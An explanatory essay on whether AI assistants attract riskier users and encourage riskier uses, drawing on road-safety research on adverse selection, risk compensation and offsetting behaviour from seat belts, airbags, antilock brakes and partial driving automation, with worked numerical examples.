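# Does AI assistance attract riskier users and riskier uses?

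## What would it mean for an AI assistant to attract riskier users and uses?

An AI assistant can make a task safer and more harm can still follow its arrival, because it may change who does the task and what they try to do. Take a nurse who comes off a night shift too tired to drive well, and who sets off for home because the car can steer. InsideEVs, in *‘Tessie Always Got My Back’*, described a case much like this. A nurse filmed herself slumped in the driver's seat of a Tesla in its self-driving mode, under a caption asking how else she was going to get home. (She looked asleep, though she later said that her eyes were open.)

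Perhaps such cars attract exhausted shift workers, who were already dangerous drivers. Or perhaps the car changed the decision, and without it the nurse would have slept at the hospital or called a taxi. Insurance economists have long studied who buys protection, while road-safety researchers have studied what drivers do once they have it. An OECD expert group that began work in 1987 reviewed the road-safety research in *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System*. Both questions also apply to AI, and they need separate terms.

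### Who takes it up

Adverse selection means that the people who take up a product are riskier, on average, than those who do not. For example, drivers who know they nod off on motorways have a strong reason to buy a lane-departure warning. If they then drive as before, the crash rate among buyers may be high even though the warning works. Advantageous selection means that the people who take up the product are safer on average. This happens when anxious drivers pay for automatic emergency braking and also keep their distance and stay off their phones.

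Selection and behaviour look the same in a crash record. Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, point out that comparing buyers of a safety device with everyone else mixes up the kind of person who buys it with the effect of owning it. They used two years of Taiwanese insurance records, about 2.4 million observations, to study people who changed cars between one year and the next, so that the driver stayed the same while the brakes and airbags changed. This method is good but imperfect, since people often change cars when something else in their lives has changed too.

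A deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system in front of users) can do better by offering access at random. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) did this with hospital patients, offering a free chatbot before a random set of appointments. Patients used it before 998 of 5,828 visits, about 17%. Younger patients, men, employed people and first-time visitors were more likely to use it, so the users were not a representative sample of the patients. These differences don't show whether the users were *riskier*, because younger patients are usually less ill, but first-time visitors may know less about what to ask.

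### What people do with it

Behavioural adaptation is any change in what people do because assistance is present. Some sources, such as the page *Behavioural Adaptation* on the Canadian road-safety site Brain on Board, use the term only for changes that make things worse. The wider sense is more useful because some people become more careful when they get help, and the overall effect includes those changes too.

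Risk compensation is adaptation in which people offset part of a safety improvement by taking more risk. Economists also call it offsetting behaviour. One example from Brain on Board is a driver who goes faster in bad weather because the car has traction control.

Complacency, by contrast, is when a person does the same task but monitors it less. Hardman (2020), in *Travel Behavior Changes Among Users of Partially Automated Vehicles*, interviewed 36 Californian owners of Teslas with Autopilot, a form of partial automation that steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. Eleven said they used their phones while Autopilot was engaged. Doing so on a commute they would have driven anyway is only complacency.

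A new use is a task that the person would not have attempted without the assistant. Seventeen of the same 36 owners said they had made trips that they would not have made in their previous car. These are recollections from a small group, and everyone who credited Autopilot with the extra travel also gave other reasons, such as low running costs. Still, extra trips are a separate issue from phone use at the wheel, because a camera that checks the driver's eyes will help curb phone use but won't prevent the extra trips.

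All of these can happen on one trip. The nurse makes a drive she would otherwise have skipped, takes the fast road because the car keeps to its lane well, and then stops watching the road.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Before the assistant is introduced, careful people cause 1 harm per 1,000 tasks and careless people cause 5. Four in five people are careful, so the average is 1.8 harms per 1,000 tasks.

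| | Careful people | Careless people | Share who are careful | Average harms per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 1 | 5 | 80% | 1.8 |
| The assistant halves everyone's risk | 0.5 | 2.5 | 80% | 0.9 |
| People attempt harder tasks, which raises risk by half | 0.75 | 3.75 | 80% | 1.35 |
| Users turn out to be half careful, half careless | 0.75 | 3.75 | 50% | 2.25 |

The fall from 1.8 to 0.9 is the technical effect, which is the change in risk when the same people do the same tasks with the assistant. Developers' tests mostly measure this effect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, argues that people easily mistake better performance for better safety, and that operators may offset the gain from a safety device by taking more risks.

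The rise from 0.9 to 1.35 is adaptation, and in this example it cancels half of the assistant's benefit. If people had doubled their risk, they would have cancelled all of it.

The rise from 1.35 to 2.25 is a composition effect, a change in average risk caused by a different mix of users or tasks while each user's own risk stays the same. The average rose because careless people make up half of the users but only a fifth of the population.

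Each person's risk is now a quarter lower than before (1 has become 0.75, and 5 has become 3.75), yet the users' average risk is 2.25, compared with 1.8 in the original population. The assistant multiplies average risk by 0.5, the adaptation by 1.5 and the changed mix of users by about 1.67, which together make 1.25. Ratios are a safer way to separate these effects than subtraction, which makes the size of each step depend on the order. The changed mix adds 0.9 if it comes last and 1.2 if it comes first. The ratios are the same in any order, provided that the assistant and the adaptation change everyone's risk in the same proportion.

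Comparing users with non-users is even more misleading. Suppose 1,000 people do 1,000 tasks each in a year, and all 200 careless people and 200 of the 800 careful ones take up the assistant. The users now cause 2.25 harms per 1,000 tasks, and the non-users, all of them careful, cause 1. Users therefore cause more than twice as much harm per task as non-users, even though the yearly total has fallen from 1,800 harms to 1,500.

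### Help in name only

A system's technical effect depends on what it does, but people adapt their behaviour to what they believe it does. An AI is only nominally present when a person acts as if it protects them while it does little for the task at hand. Brain on Board mentions people who drive while impaired because their car has a lane-departure warning. The warning concerns lane markings, so it will not help a driver who is slow to react to a child stepping off the kerb.

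In the worked example, this means removing the halving and keeping the harder tasks. Careful people go from 1 harm to 1.5, and careless people from 5 to 7.5. The same people take part, but all of them are now more dangerous, so the average rises from 1.8 to 2.7.

There is little laboratory evidence on whether people behave like this. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, had people play a card game in which turning over more cards means taking more risk. They told the players that a brain–computer interface tuned by AI was improving their thinking with inaudible sounds, but it played nothing. The 27 players whose data they analysed expected to score about 480 points with the device and 347 without. Being told that the device was on had no clear effect on how many cards people turned. But players who expected more from it turned more cards when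 it was supposedly running. The experimenters did not assign these expectations, so hopeful players may differ from sceptical ones in other ways. If higher expectations do lead people to take more risk, an average effect near zero can hide a group of believers who take more risk.

Inflated expectations may also have no effect on what people do. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) told 28 students that an ordinary computer mouse had AI support. The students expected to do better with it, but their speed and accuracy did not change. The experiment did not measure risk-taking, so it reduces the worry only a little.

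*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) found that people wearing a bicycle helmet took more risk in laboratory tests than people wearing a baseball cap. Both held an eye tracker, and the researchers had presented the helmet only as a mount for it. The helmet could not protect the wearers from anything in the tests. I would not rely heavily on one experiment, but it suggests that people can feel protected without reasoning about what the protection is for.

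### Compared with what?

Whether attracting riskier users and uses is bad depends on what those people would have done if the assistant had not existed. For a new use, the comparison is with not acting, but for a risky person who would have acted anyway, it is with that person acting without help.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tired driver crashes on 10 of every 100,000 trips without automation and on 6 with partial automation, while a taxi crashes on 1. If the nurse would have driven home anyway, the automation prevents 4 crashes per 100,000 such trips. If she would have taken a taxi, it adds 5. The automation therefore reduces crashes only if more than five in nine of the tired people who rely on it would have driven anyway, and crash records don't include that fraction.

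The same reasoning shows why attracting a risky user can reduce harm. In the worked example, each careless person who adopts the assistant causes 1.25 fewer harms per 1,000 tasks, while each careful person causes only 0.25 fewer. A deployer who turned careless people away would lower the average harm rate among users but lose most of the benefit.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Someone with chest pain who has no chatbot to ask may go to a doctor, or may do nothing. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts exclusion from AI as a possible deprivation, alongside the possible harm from heavy use. A new use may also replace a different activity. Nine of Hardman's interviewees had replaced some flights with drives. Airline travel is far safer per mile than driving, so even a very good driving aid could leave them at greater risk.

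A deployer can also push people from one alternative to another. On the manual page for its *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, Tesla suggests that a drowsy driver consider stopping to rest. MobileSyrup (2025) reported newer in-car messages that responded to drowsiness or lane drift by proposing Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced mode, which still needs a watchful driver. That offer may be useful to someone who would have kept driving anyway, but it gives someone who was about to pull over a reason not to.

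### Harm per use and total harm

Total harm is harm per use multiplied by the number of uses, and an assistant that makes a task easier will often increase the number of uses. The 400 users in the worked example caused 1,200 harms before they had the assistant and 900 after. If they also did a third more tasks at the new rate, they would cause 1,200 harms again.

Driving gives an idea of how much assistance can increase use. *Partially Automated Vehicles Are Increasing Vehicle Miles Traveled* (Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn, 2021) estimates that Tesla owners with Autopilot drove 4,888 more miles a year than comparable owners without it. For someone who would otherwise drive 12,000 miles a year, the system would have to cut crashes per mile by about 29% to keep expected crashes level. The required cut is probably smaller, because much of the extra driving is long-distance, and motorway miles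 are safer than most. Still, a 20% cut in crashes per mile would not be enough to show that there will be fewer crashes.

The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to switch the system on for a trip already planned needs to know the harm per use. A regulator needs to know the total harm, and should weigh it against any benefit from the extra trips.

### What would show the claim false?

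The claim that an AI assistant attracts riskier users and uses combines several claims, and each can be false even if the others are true. Adverse selection requires that people who took up the assistant had worse records beforehand than people who did not. The claim about new uses requires that people given access at random attempt different tasks, or more of them, than people without access. Risk compensation requires that access leads people to make bolder choices. The claim that matters most to the public, that more harm follows, requires total harm to be higher in the whole group with access, including those who never used the assistant, than in the group without access.

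In the first experiment of Chen and Zhang's *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025), 55 students inflated balloons on a screen, earning a little with each pump and losing it all if the balloon burst. When a computer did the pumping and the students only decided when to stop, they stopped sooner, averaging 14.8 pumps against 17.0 by hand (counting only balloons that didn't burst). This greater caution is the opposite of what risk compensation would predict, but the computer offered no protection against a burst, so the experiment tested the effect of handing over control rather than of feeling safe. In a later experiment, students had a decision aid and took more risks when it was more reliable, as risk compensation would predict.

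A deployer's own logs will not supply most of these observations, because platform data cover only active users and include no comparison population. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* likens relying on such data to studying smoking by looking only at people who buy cigarettes. In the worked example, the logs would show the 2.25 but not the 1.8 from before or the fall from 1,800 harms to 1,500.

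## When should we expect people to take more risk because help is present?

Chen and Zhang's students became more cautious in one experiment and bolder in another, so a theory of risk compensation has to predict when people will take more risk as well as explain why they might. The usual starting point is to assume that users weigh the larger reward from succeeding at something more ambitious against the higher chance of failure, and that help changes this trade-off.

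### How much to attempt

*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models an AI laboratory as a single decision-maker that chooses how capable a system to release once safety research has made release less dangerous. The same mathematics applies to anyone who faces one fixed bad outcome and a good outcome that improves with ambition, including a person with an AI assistant.

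The user picks a level of ambition, x, where zero means attempting nothing that could go wrong. The chance of success is e^(−x/S), where S stands for safety. This chance falls as x rises, but more slowly when S is large. Success is worth x + k to the user, and failure is worth nothing. Here k is what the user keeps by attempting nothing risky. A homeowner deciding whether to rewire a kitchen with a chatbot's help has a large k if the old wiring works well.

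The user chooses x to maximize exp(−x/S) × (x + k), the chance of success times the value of success. Increasing x raises the value at a proportional rate of 1/(x + k) and lowers the chance at a proportional rate of 1/S. If S is at least k, the best choice is x = S − k, where the two rates are equal, and the chance of success is exp(−1 + k/S). If S is smaller than k, the best choice is x = 0.

As S grows, k/S shrinks, so for any positive k a safer tool leads to more failures once the user has started to rely on it. Take k = 1. When safety, S, rises from 2 to 4, the best level of ambition, x, rises from 1 to 3, and the chance of success drops from 61% to 47%. If the user had kept x at 1, the chance of success would have risen to 78%. Ambition triples when safety doubles because doubling S makes it worth doubling x + k, and k is fixed.

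A sensible user could take this extra risk. The expected value of the gamble rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so the extra ambition is worth the extra failures, at least if those failures harm only the user.

The overshoot depends on k. If k is zero, the chance of success is 37% at every level of safety, because people take just enough extra risk to cancel each improvement. If k is negative, the user would rather fail than carry on as before, and better help reduces failures. For example, with k = −1, raising S from 2 to 4 lifts the chance of success from 22% to 29%. Someone in severe pain with no doctor to see might be in that position, and would take a large gamble even without better help.

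### Why the effect can reverse

So far we have assumed that ambition can grow without limit, which Trammell regards as unrealistic. The homeowner, for example, has only one kitchen. We now assume that x cannot go above 3, with k still at 1.

| Safety (S) | Ambition the user chooses (x) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 (the limit) | 47% |
| 6 | 3 | 61% |
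| 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 20 | 3 | 86% |

The chance of success follows a U-shape as a tool improves. When the tool is poor, nobody relies on it and nothing goes wrong. As it gets better, people attempt more and fail more. Once they are attempting everything they want to, further safety improvements reduce failures. Trammell's example is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, no one would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. After flying became common, further safety work greatly reduced the crashes per flight.

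A trial of a mediocre assistant and a trial of an excellent one could therefore produce opposite results, and both results could be correct. The turning point will be less sharp in practice than in the table, because even people close to their limit can usually take a little more risk.

The effect depends most on how much the danger currently holds people back. Trammell uses heroin as a thought experiment. It kills fewer people than alcohol does, largely because its dangers keep most people away from it. If it became as safe as alcohol, more people might eventually use it than now drink, and it would then kill more people than alcohol does. A reader commenting on the post called this condition "meaningful restraint" and doubted that AI developers were showing much of it. Trammell agreed that there wasn't a ton of it in 2024, but thought this might well change, and took no firm view on how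 large the effect is for AI. Restraint matters for users too. An AI assistant could increase risk-taking more in someone who has been too afraid to do their own electrical work than in someone who already acts on whatever a chatbot suggests.

Whether people take more risk also depends on the kind of help. In the model, doubling S lets the user double x at the same chance of success, so added safety gives the user a reason to be more ambitious. By contrast, an emergency brake that works only at town speeds protects drivers doing what they already do and gives them no reason to go faster on the motorway. Trammell recommends looking for safety work like this, which makes the planned use safer without making the bolder use much safer.

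The exact percentages depend on the choice of an exponential curve, so they deserve no weight. If k is zero and the chance of success is instead 1 − x²/S, people still take enough extra risk to offset every improvement, but their success rate stays at two thirds rather than 37%.

### When users misjudge the help

Now suppose S is really 2 but the user believes it is 4. The user picks x = 3 and expects to succeed 47% of the time, but succeeds only 22% of the time. The gamble is worth 0.89 on average, less than the 1 from attempting nothing. This user would be better off without the tool, unlike a well-informed user, who benefits from better help despite failing more often.

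This case models an AI that is present in name only. Its arrival leaves S at 2 and changes only the user's belief, and the chance of success falls from 61% to 22%. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* describes how this might happen with search engines. If a company announces that it screens people's searches for signs of disease, users may assume that it will warn them when they need a doctor, and put off seeing one. But in one study only about 16% of users had searched for their symptoms before diagnosis, and screening can do little for people who never type anything relevant.

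The opposite mistake, underrating a safety improvement, reduces failures. If S rises from 2 to 4 and the user doesn't notice, x stays at 1 and the chance of success rises to 78%. The user is less ambitious than would be best, so the gamble is worth 1.56 when it could have been worth 1.89. But anyone who cares only about accidents should like safety improvements that people underrate.

Overconfidence does not always make compensation stronger. If a user always believes that S is twice its true value, their success rate falls from 22% to 17% when the true S goes from 2 to 4. This is a smaller drop than the well-informed user's, though it starts from a much lower rate. Trammell shows that compensation gets stronger when people overestimate the *improvement*. An update that makes a chatbot sound much more authoritative but only slightly more accurate is therefore worrying, even if users had judged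 the old version correctly.

*Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) models a person who weighs a chance of harm against a chance of some benefit, and who underestimates moderate risks more than very small or very large ones. A safer environment can then lead people to switch from a risk they judge well to one they judge badly, so a regulator could sometimes make people better off by making their surroundings less safe. The paper proves that such cases can exist but doesn't show that they are common, and the result depends heavily on the assumed pattern of bias.

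Economists disagree about whether help can backfire only when people misjudge the risk. In 1975, Sam Peltzman built a model to argue that drivers offset car-safety rules by taking more risk. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz recount that W. Kip Viscusi, using a similar model, thought safety measures could conceivably raise accidents if people misjudged the odds, but that the conditions for this were hard to meet. In Trammell's model, help can backfire even when people judge the odds correctly. Much of the difference probably comes from how much people can gain from taking more risk in each model. In Trammell's model, this effect disappears once users reach their limit, so it is most plausible for activities that people badly want to do and currently avoid out of fear.

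### Help that replaces care and help that rewards it

People can also respond by taking less care over the same task. Hoy and colleagues modeled this with drivers who weigh the expected harm from accidents against the effort of driving carefully. The model separates technologies that make an accident less likely, such as lane-departure warnings, from those that make it less harmful, such as airbags.

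In their model, anything that reduces the loss from an accident reduces care, because care then prevents less harm. Technologies that reduce the chance of an accident can either increase or reduce care. A device is a *substitute* for care if it makes care less useful, and a *complement* if it makes care more useful. A lane-departure warning is plausibly a substitute, since it may give people the confidence to drive when tired. Better brakes might be complements, because an alert driver can do more with them, or substitutes, because they make higher speeds less dangerous.

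The table uses invented numbers to show the difference. An accident costs the driver £1,000, and each driver either takes care or doesn't. The last two columns show the most that two drivers would pay for each device. One finds taking care easy (the effort is as bad as losing £5), and the other finds it a great burden (as bad as losing £60).

| | Accident chance with care | Accident chance without care | What care saves | Value if care costs £5 | Value if care costs £60 |
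|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 2% | 6% | £40 | – | – |
| Substitute | 1.5% | 3% | £15 | £5 | £30 |
| Complement | 0.5% | 5.5% | £50 | £15 | £5 |
| Device that halves the loss | 2% | 6% | £20 | £10 | £30 |

For a third driver, care costs £30. Without a device, this driver takes care, because it saves £40. With the substitute, care saves only £15, so the driver stops taking care and the chance of an accident rises from 2% to 3%, even though the device lowers the risk of both careful and careless driving. The complement has the opposite effect on a driver whose care costs £45. That driver is careless without a device but takes care with the complement, and the chance of an accident falls from 6% to 0.5%.

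With the same numbers, if every device costs £12, the driver who finds care easy buys only the complement, while the driver who finds it a burden buys the substitute and the loss-halving device but not the complement. Hoy and colleagues derive the general result that people who find care a burden choose more of a substitute and less of a complement. (Their fifth proposition has this the wrong way round, but the equation behind it is clear.) Adverse selection and reduced care can therefore both arise because the device does a job some people would rather not do.

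Drivers may also differ in how much they stand to lose. Those with more to lose take more care and also buy more of a complement, which produces advantageous selection. The model gives no firm prediction for these drivers when the product is a substitute.

An AI assistant can replace a user's own effort or depend on it. A chatbot that drafts a whole tenancy agreement is a substitute for reading the law, and should appeal most to people who dislike reading it. A tool that marks the doubtful clauses in an agreement is little use to anyone who won't then look at them. Developers can often choose which kind to build, and their choice partly determines who uses it.

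### Does risk return to where it started?

The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), each person has a target level of risk, set by what they expect to gain and lose from risky and safe behaviour. When the risk they perceive falls below the target, they act more boldly until it comes back up, so someone given a ladder that is twice as stable would climb twice as high. When the perceived risk rises above the target, they become more careful.

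Wilde compares the accident rate to the temperature of a house with a thermostat. Opening a window cools the house for a while, but the heating brings the temperature back, and only a new thermostat setting changes it for good. In his view, better engineering reduces accidents per hour of activity only temporarily, and a lasting fall requires people to want safety more. Wilde therefore had great confidence in rewarding workers for staying free of accidents.

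Even under this theory, assistance that helps in name only can do lasting harm. The ILO Encyclopaedia allows for a permanent gap between actual and target risk if people consistently misjudge the danger, just as a thermometer that always reads too high will leave a house too cold however well the heating works. If people misjudge the danger only at first, experience should correct them, provided they find out about the accidents. A homeowner whose faulty wiring has not yet caused a fire, for example, has had no experience that would reveal the danger.

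The main objection to Wilde is that he treats complete offset as a law, when it is one possibility among many. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), Evans gives a formula in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change that engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour. If f is 0, people don't respond. If brakes should prevent 10% of crashes and f is −0.4, they prevent 6%. Under risk homeostasis, f is always −1. Evans reviewed the evidence on traffic measures and found results ranging from measures that did better than expected to measures that backfired.

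Trammell's theoretical model leads to the same objection. It gives f = −1 when k is exactly zero and ambition has no limit, but there is no reason to expect either condition to hold in general. f is about −1.8 for the user with k = 1 whose safety went from 2 to 4, and 0 for a user already at the limit.

Homeostasis is also a claim about psychology, and evidence of risk compensation does not establish it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the Covid-19 pandemic, draws this distinction. People may stand closer to someone in a mask to restore a preferred level of risk, or simply because the mask lets them get the same benefit from standing closer at less risk. The second explanation does not require a target level of risk, and it allows closer contact to offset only part of the mask's protection. In that study, the offset was at most partial.

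### What to check in a new case

Drivers, patients and programmers differ in many ways, but the models point to the same few facts about each of them.

People have to notice the protection, or at least believe in it, before they take more risk because of it. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which invite people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which don't. Evans expects almost no response to the steel beams inside car doors, because most drivers don't know they are there. A chatbot's help is obvious to its users, but a filter that silently removes dangerous errors from its answers is hidden, like the door beams. The bicycle helmets in Gamble and Walker's experiment may be an exception, since the wearers took more risk without thinking of the helmets as protection. Noticing can also take time. Drivers may learn that cars have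 become safer partly by seeing fewer friends get injured, so a study that ends after a month may miss most of the adaptation.

People also need something to gain. A driver who is late gains much more from speed than one out for a Sunday drive. But Bjoernskau argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that a motive is necessary but not sufficient, because drivers also need a way to act on it. A driver stuck in traffic cannot use better brakes to arrive sooner. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes and colleagues tested a simulated driving task in which people could adjust enough to cancel a change in risk, and found that on some driving behaviours they more than cancelled it. For an AI assistant, we should therefore look at what users can do with an answer. A pharmacist who must get a prescription before handing over a drug has less room to act on bad advice than someone with a full medicine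 cabinet.

Finally, it matters who bears the loss. When the driver whose care costs £30 gets the device that halves the loss, taking care is no longer worthwhile, and the chance of an accident rises from 2% to 6%. The driver is still better off, but a pedestrian faces three times the danger, and the device does nothing to reduce the pedestrian's injuries. Hoy and colleagues conclude that technologies which only reduce the user's own loss leave everyone else worse off and would justify a tax. They conclude that technologies which prevent accidents would justify a subsidy, unless users cut back their care so far that they become more dangerous overall.

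However, people who can pass the loss to others will not necessarily *respond* more to help. In Trammell's model, a user who suffers little from failure has a small k. With k = 0.2 and no limit on ambition, raising S from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of success only from 41% to 39%, while with k = 1 it falls from 61% to 47%. The first user was already reckless without help, so had less caution to give up. A landlord who never read the tenancy law, and whose mistakes harm his tenants rather than him, may behave much the same with a chatbot as without one.

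## What did earlier safety devices show about who adopts them and how they behave?

Airbags, antilock brakes and seat belts spread slowly, so for years only some drivers had them. Researchers used those years to test whether better-protected drivers take more risks. But most drivers chose their own cars, so researchers cannot tell from crash records alone whether the devices changed how people drove or attracted people who already drove differently.

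### Counting deaths across a whole country

One way to avoid this problem is to count everyone's deaths, regardless of who bought what. Peltzman did this in 1975 for the American rules of 1966, which required new cars to have seat belts and other protection. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, describes his method in a literature review. He projected the pattern of deaths from before the rules forward, allowing for factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment, but his projection implied that they would have been about the same. Fewer car occupants were dying but more pedestrians were, and he concluded that drivers had offset almost all of the benefit.

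The conclusion depends on the projection of how many people would have died without the rules. Suppose that 50,000 people die in a year under the rules and 60,000 would have died without them. If the projection was 50,000, the equipment looks useless, and the national total cannot show whether drivers became bolder or the projection was 10,000 too low.

Critics attacked Peltzman's study on these grounds and others. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected its assumptions, model and data. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt the equations behind the projection and found them unstable. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran the basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting behavior. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting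 behaviour*, did find some, but its effect was much smaller than the safety gain from engineering.

In Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his 1975 study primitive and says his critics dispute only the size of the response, not the theory. This slightly understates the criticism, since Robertson also disputed the theory.

National totals also don't show who was driving the new cars. If cautious people bought them first, the equipment went to those who needed it least, and deaths would fall by less than engineers expected even if nobody drove differently.

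### Letting chance assign the car

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied antilock brakes in Munich. These brakes stop the wheels from locking under hard braking so that the car can still steer. The researchers removed selection by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and observed driving in 1985 and 1986.

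The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took bends more sharply, held their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision, according to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid. Aschenbrenner and Biehl had set out to test risk homeostasis, a theory that predicts an unchanged accident rate.

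But the two groups had different kinds of crashes. Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, notes that the crashes the brakes apparently caused were less severe than the ones they prevented. So the brakes probably reduced harm, even though they did not reduce the number of crashes.

Taxi drivers also have an unusually strong motive to hurry. The American road-safety agency, NHTSA, lent instrumented cars to drivers for two months, with antilock brakes in one month and ordinary brakes in the other. The type of brake made no significant difference to their speed, following distance or overtaking. In a roadside study, NHTSA found no sign that cars with antilock brakes went faster. Its researchers concluded that drivers were not adapting to the brakes on real roads.

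This conclusion is probably too strong. Drivers may need more than a month to discover what the brakes can do, and in a Canadian experiment described in the Flemish review, drivers who had been shown the extra control took a curve faster than drivers who had not. Still, under the theory, we would expect the contrast with Munich if ordinary drivers gain less from speed.

Evans avoided selection in another way, by studying seven General Motors models that had no antilock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. People who bought the newer version got the brakes whether they wanted them or not. On wet roads, cars with the brakes were about 32% less likely to run into the car ahead, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase could reflect reckless driving, but it may only mean that the car behind had ordinary brakes and could not stop as quickly. A change in the types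 of crash is therefore weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

### Following drivers who choose for themselves

Random assignment cannot show who would have wanted the device. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when only some cars had airbags and antilock brakes. In that time, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes.

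They jointly estimated who acquired each device and what happened to the owners afterwards. To separate the two, they needed factors that make a person more likely to have the device but don't directly affect their driving. They used insurance discounts and previous ownership of a car with the device. The discounts plausibly meet this requirement, but previous ownership is more doubtful because someone who has already bought a car with an airbag may simply be careful.

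Married drivers and drivers with some college education were more likely to have airbags. Drivers with traffic violations or other signs of risk were no more likely than others to acquire either device. Winston and colleagues concluded that the buyers were safety-conscious, which is advantageous selection.

Levitt and Porter (1999), in *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern in fatal two-vehicle crashes. Police were 19% less likely to report that drivers with airbags had been drinking, and these drivers were 13% less likely to be under 25. Simply comparing death rates in cars with and without airbags therefore overstates the benefit of airbags, since some of the difference comes from their owners being more sober. After correcting for the way fatal-crash records are collected, Levitt and Porter estimated that airbags cut the risk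 of death in direct frontal crashes by 16%, compared with 20–35% in earlier studies. Because they studied only people who had already crashed, they could not tell whether airbag owners crash more often.

Winston and colleagues found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this to mean that drivers had offset the extra safety by making faster trips. But only 16 accidents in their sample caused an evident injury or worse. Their best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of such an injury by 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a cut of about 70% to a rise of about 30%.

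They compared this 20% with an engineering forecast of up to 40% and concluded that drivers had offset much of the benefit. But elsewhere in the paper, they give the engineers' forecast as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. Compared with the injury forecast, their best estimate implies no offset. They also had no measurements of how anyone drove. Their evidence is much stronger on who acquired the devices than on how those people then drove.

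### Laws that reach reluctant drivers

A law that makes a safety device compulsory adds users who had chosen not to use it. In 1985, when New York became the first state to require seat belts, 19% of Americans wore them. By 1995 nearly every state had a law and about 68% did, according to Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. Evans used the term *selective recruitment* for the pattern in which the safest drivers start wearing belts first and the most dangerous last. Because of this pattern, comparing early wearers with other drivers makes belts look more effective than they are.

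Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 100,000 drivers who don't wear seat belts, 50,000 are careful, 30,000 are average and 20,000 are reckless. Each year, 50 of the careful drivers die, along with 60 of the average ones and 120 of the reckless ones. Wearing a belt halves any driver's risk of death and doesn't change how they drive.

| Who wears a belt | Share of drivers | Deaths | Actual fall in deaths | Fall if wearers were typical drivers |
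|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 230 | – | – |
| Careful drivers | 50% | 205 | 11% | 25% |
| Careful and average drivers | 80% | 175 | 24% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 115 | 50% | 50% |

When only careful drivers wear belts, their death rate is 86% lower than everyone else's, which makes belts look far more effective than they are. A researcher who looks at national deaths instead underestimates belts. When 80% of drivers wear them, deaths have fallen by 24%, not the 40% expected from a simple forecast, and the researcher may blame risk compensation although there has been none. Deaths have fallen less than expected because the remaining fifth of drivers account for 60 of the 115 lives that belts can save.

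Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seat belts in the United States reduced deaths by clearly less than the official estimate. They found no significant sign that people who wore belts drove more dangerously. Selective recruitment would explain both results.

Estimates of how much wearing a seat belt reduces deaths are 40–60% in crash tests and studies of people in crashes, but around 10% in studies of whole states. Maheshri and Winston blame most of the gap on researchers ignoring selection and behaviour. They acknowledge that the studies measure different things, but this may explain more of the gap than they allow. For example, a law that gets 20 more drivers in every 100 to wear belts would cut deaths by only about 10% even if belts halved everyone's risk.

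The last people to adopt a safety device may also be the ones who change their behaviour most. In a Dutch motorway experiment by Janssen, which the Flemish review also covers, people who did not normally wear seat belts drove faster when they had to wear one. Later they still showed signs of driving faster and following more closely. The first volunteers to try an AI assistant may therefore be a poor guide to how other employees will behave when an employer makes it compulsory.

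### How much of the gain do people give back?

Reviews do not support a single typical figure for the offset. Winston and colleagues say that most earlier tests found some offset, but these tests mostly used national or regional totals and had the same weaknesses as Peltzman's study. The results that Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid collects range from little effect to a complete loss of the safety benefit.

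Britain's 1983 seat-belt law is a fairly typical case. Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They left open the possibility that something other than bolder driving caused the increases. If bolder driving was the cause, drivers kept most of their own safety gain but shifted some of the harm to people outside the car.

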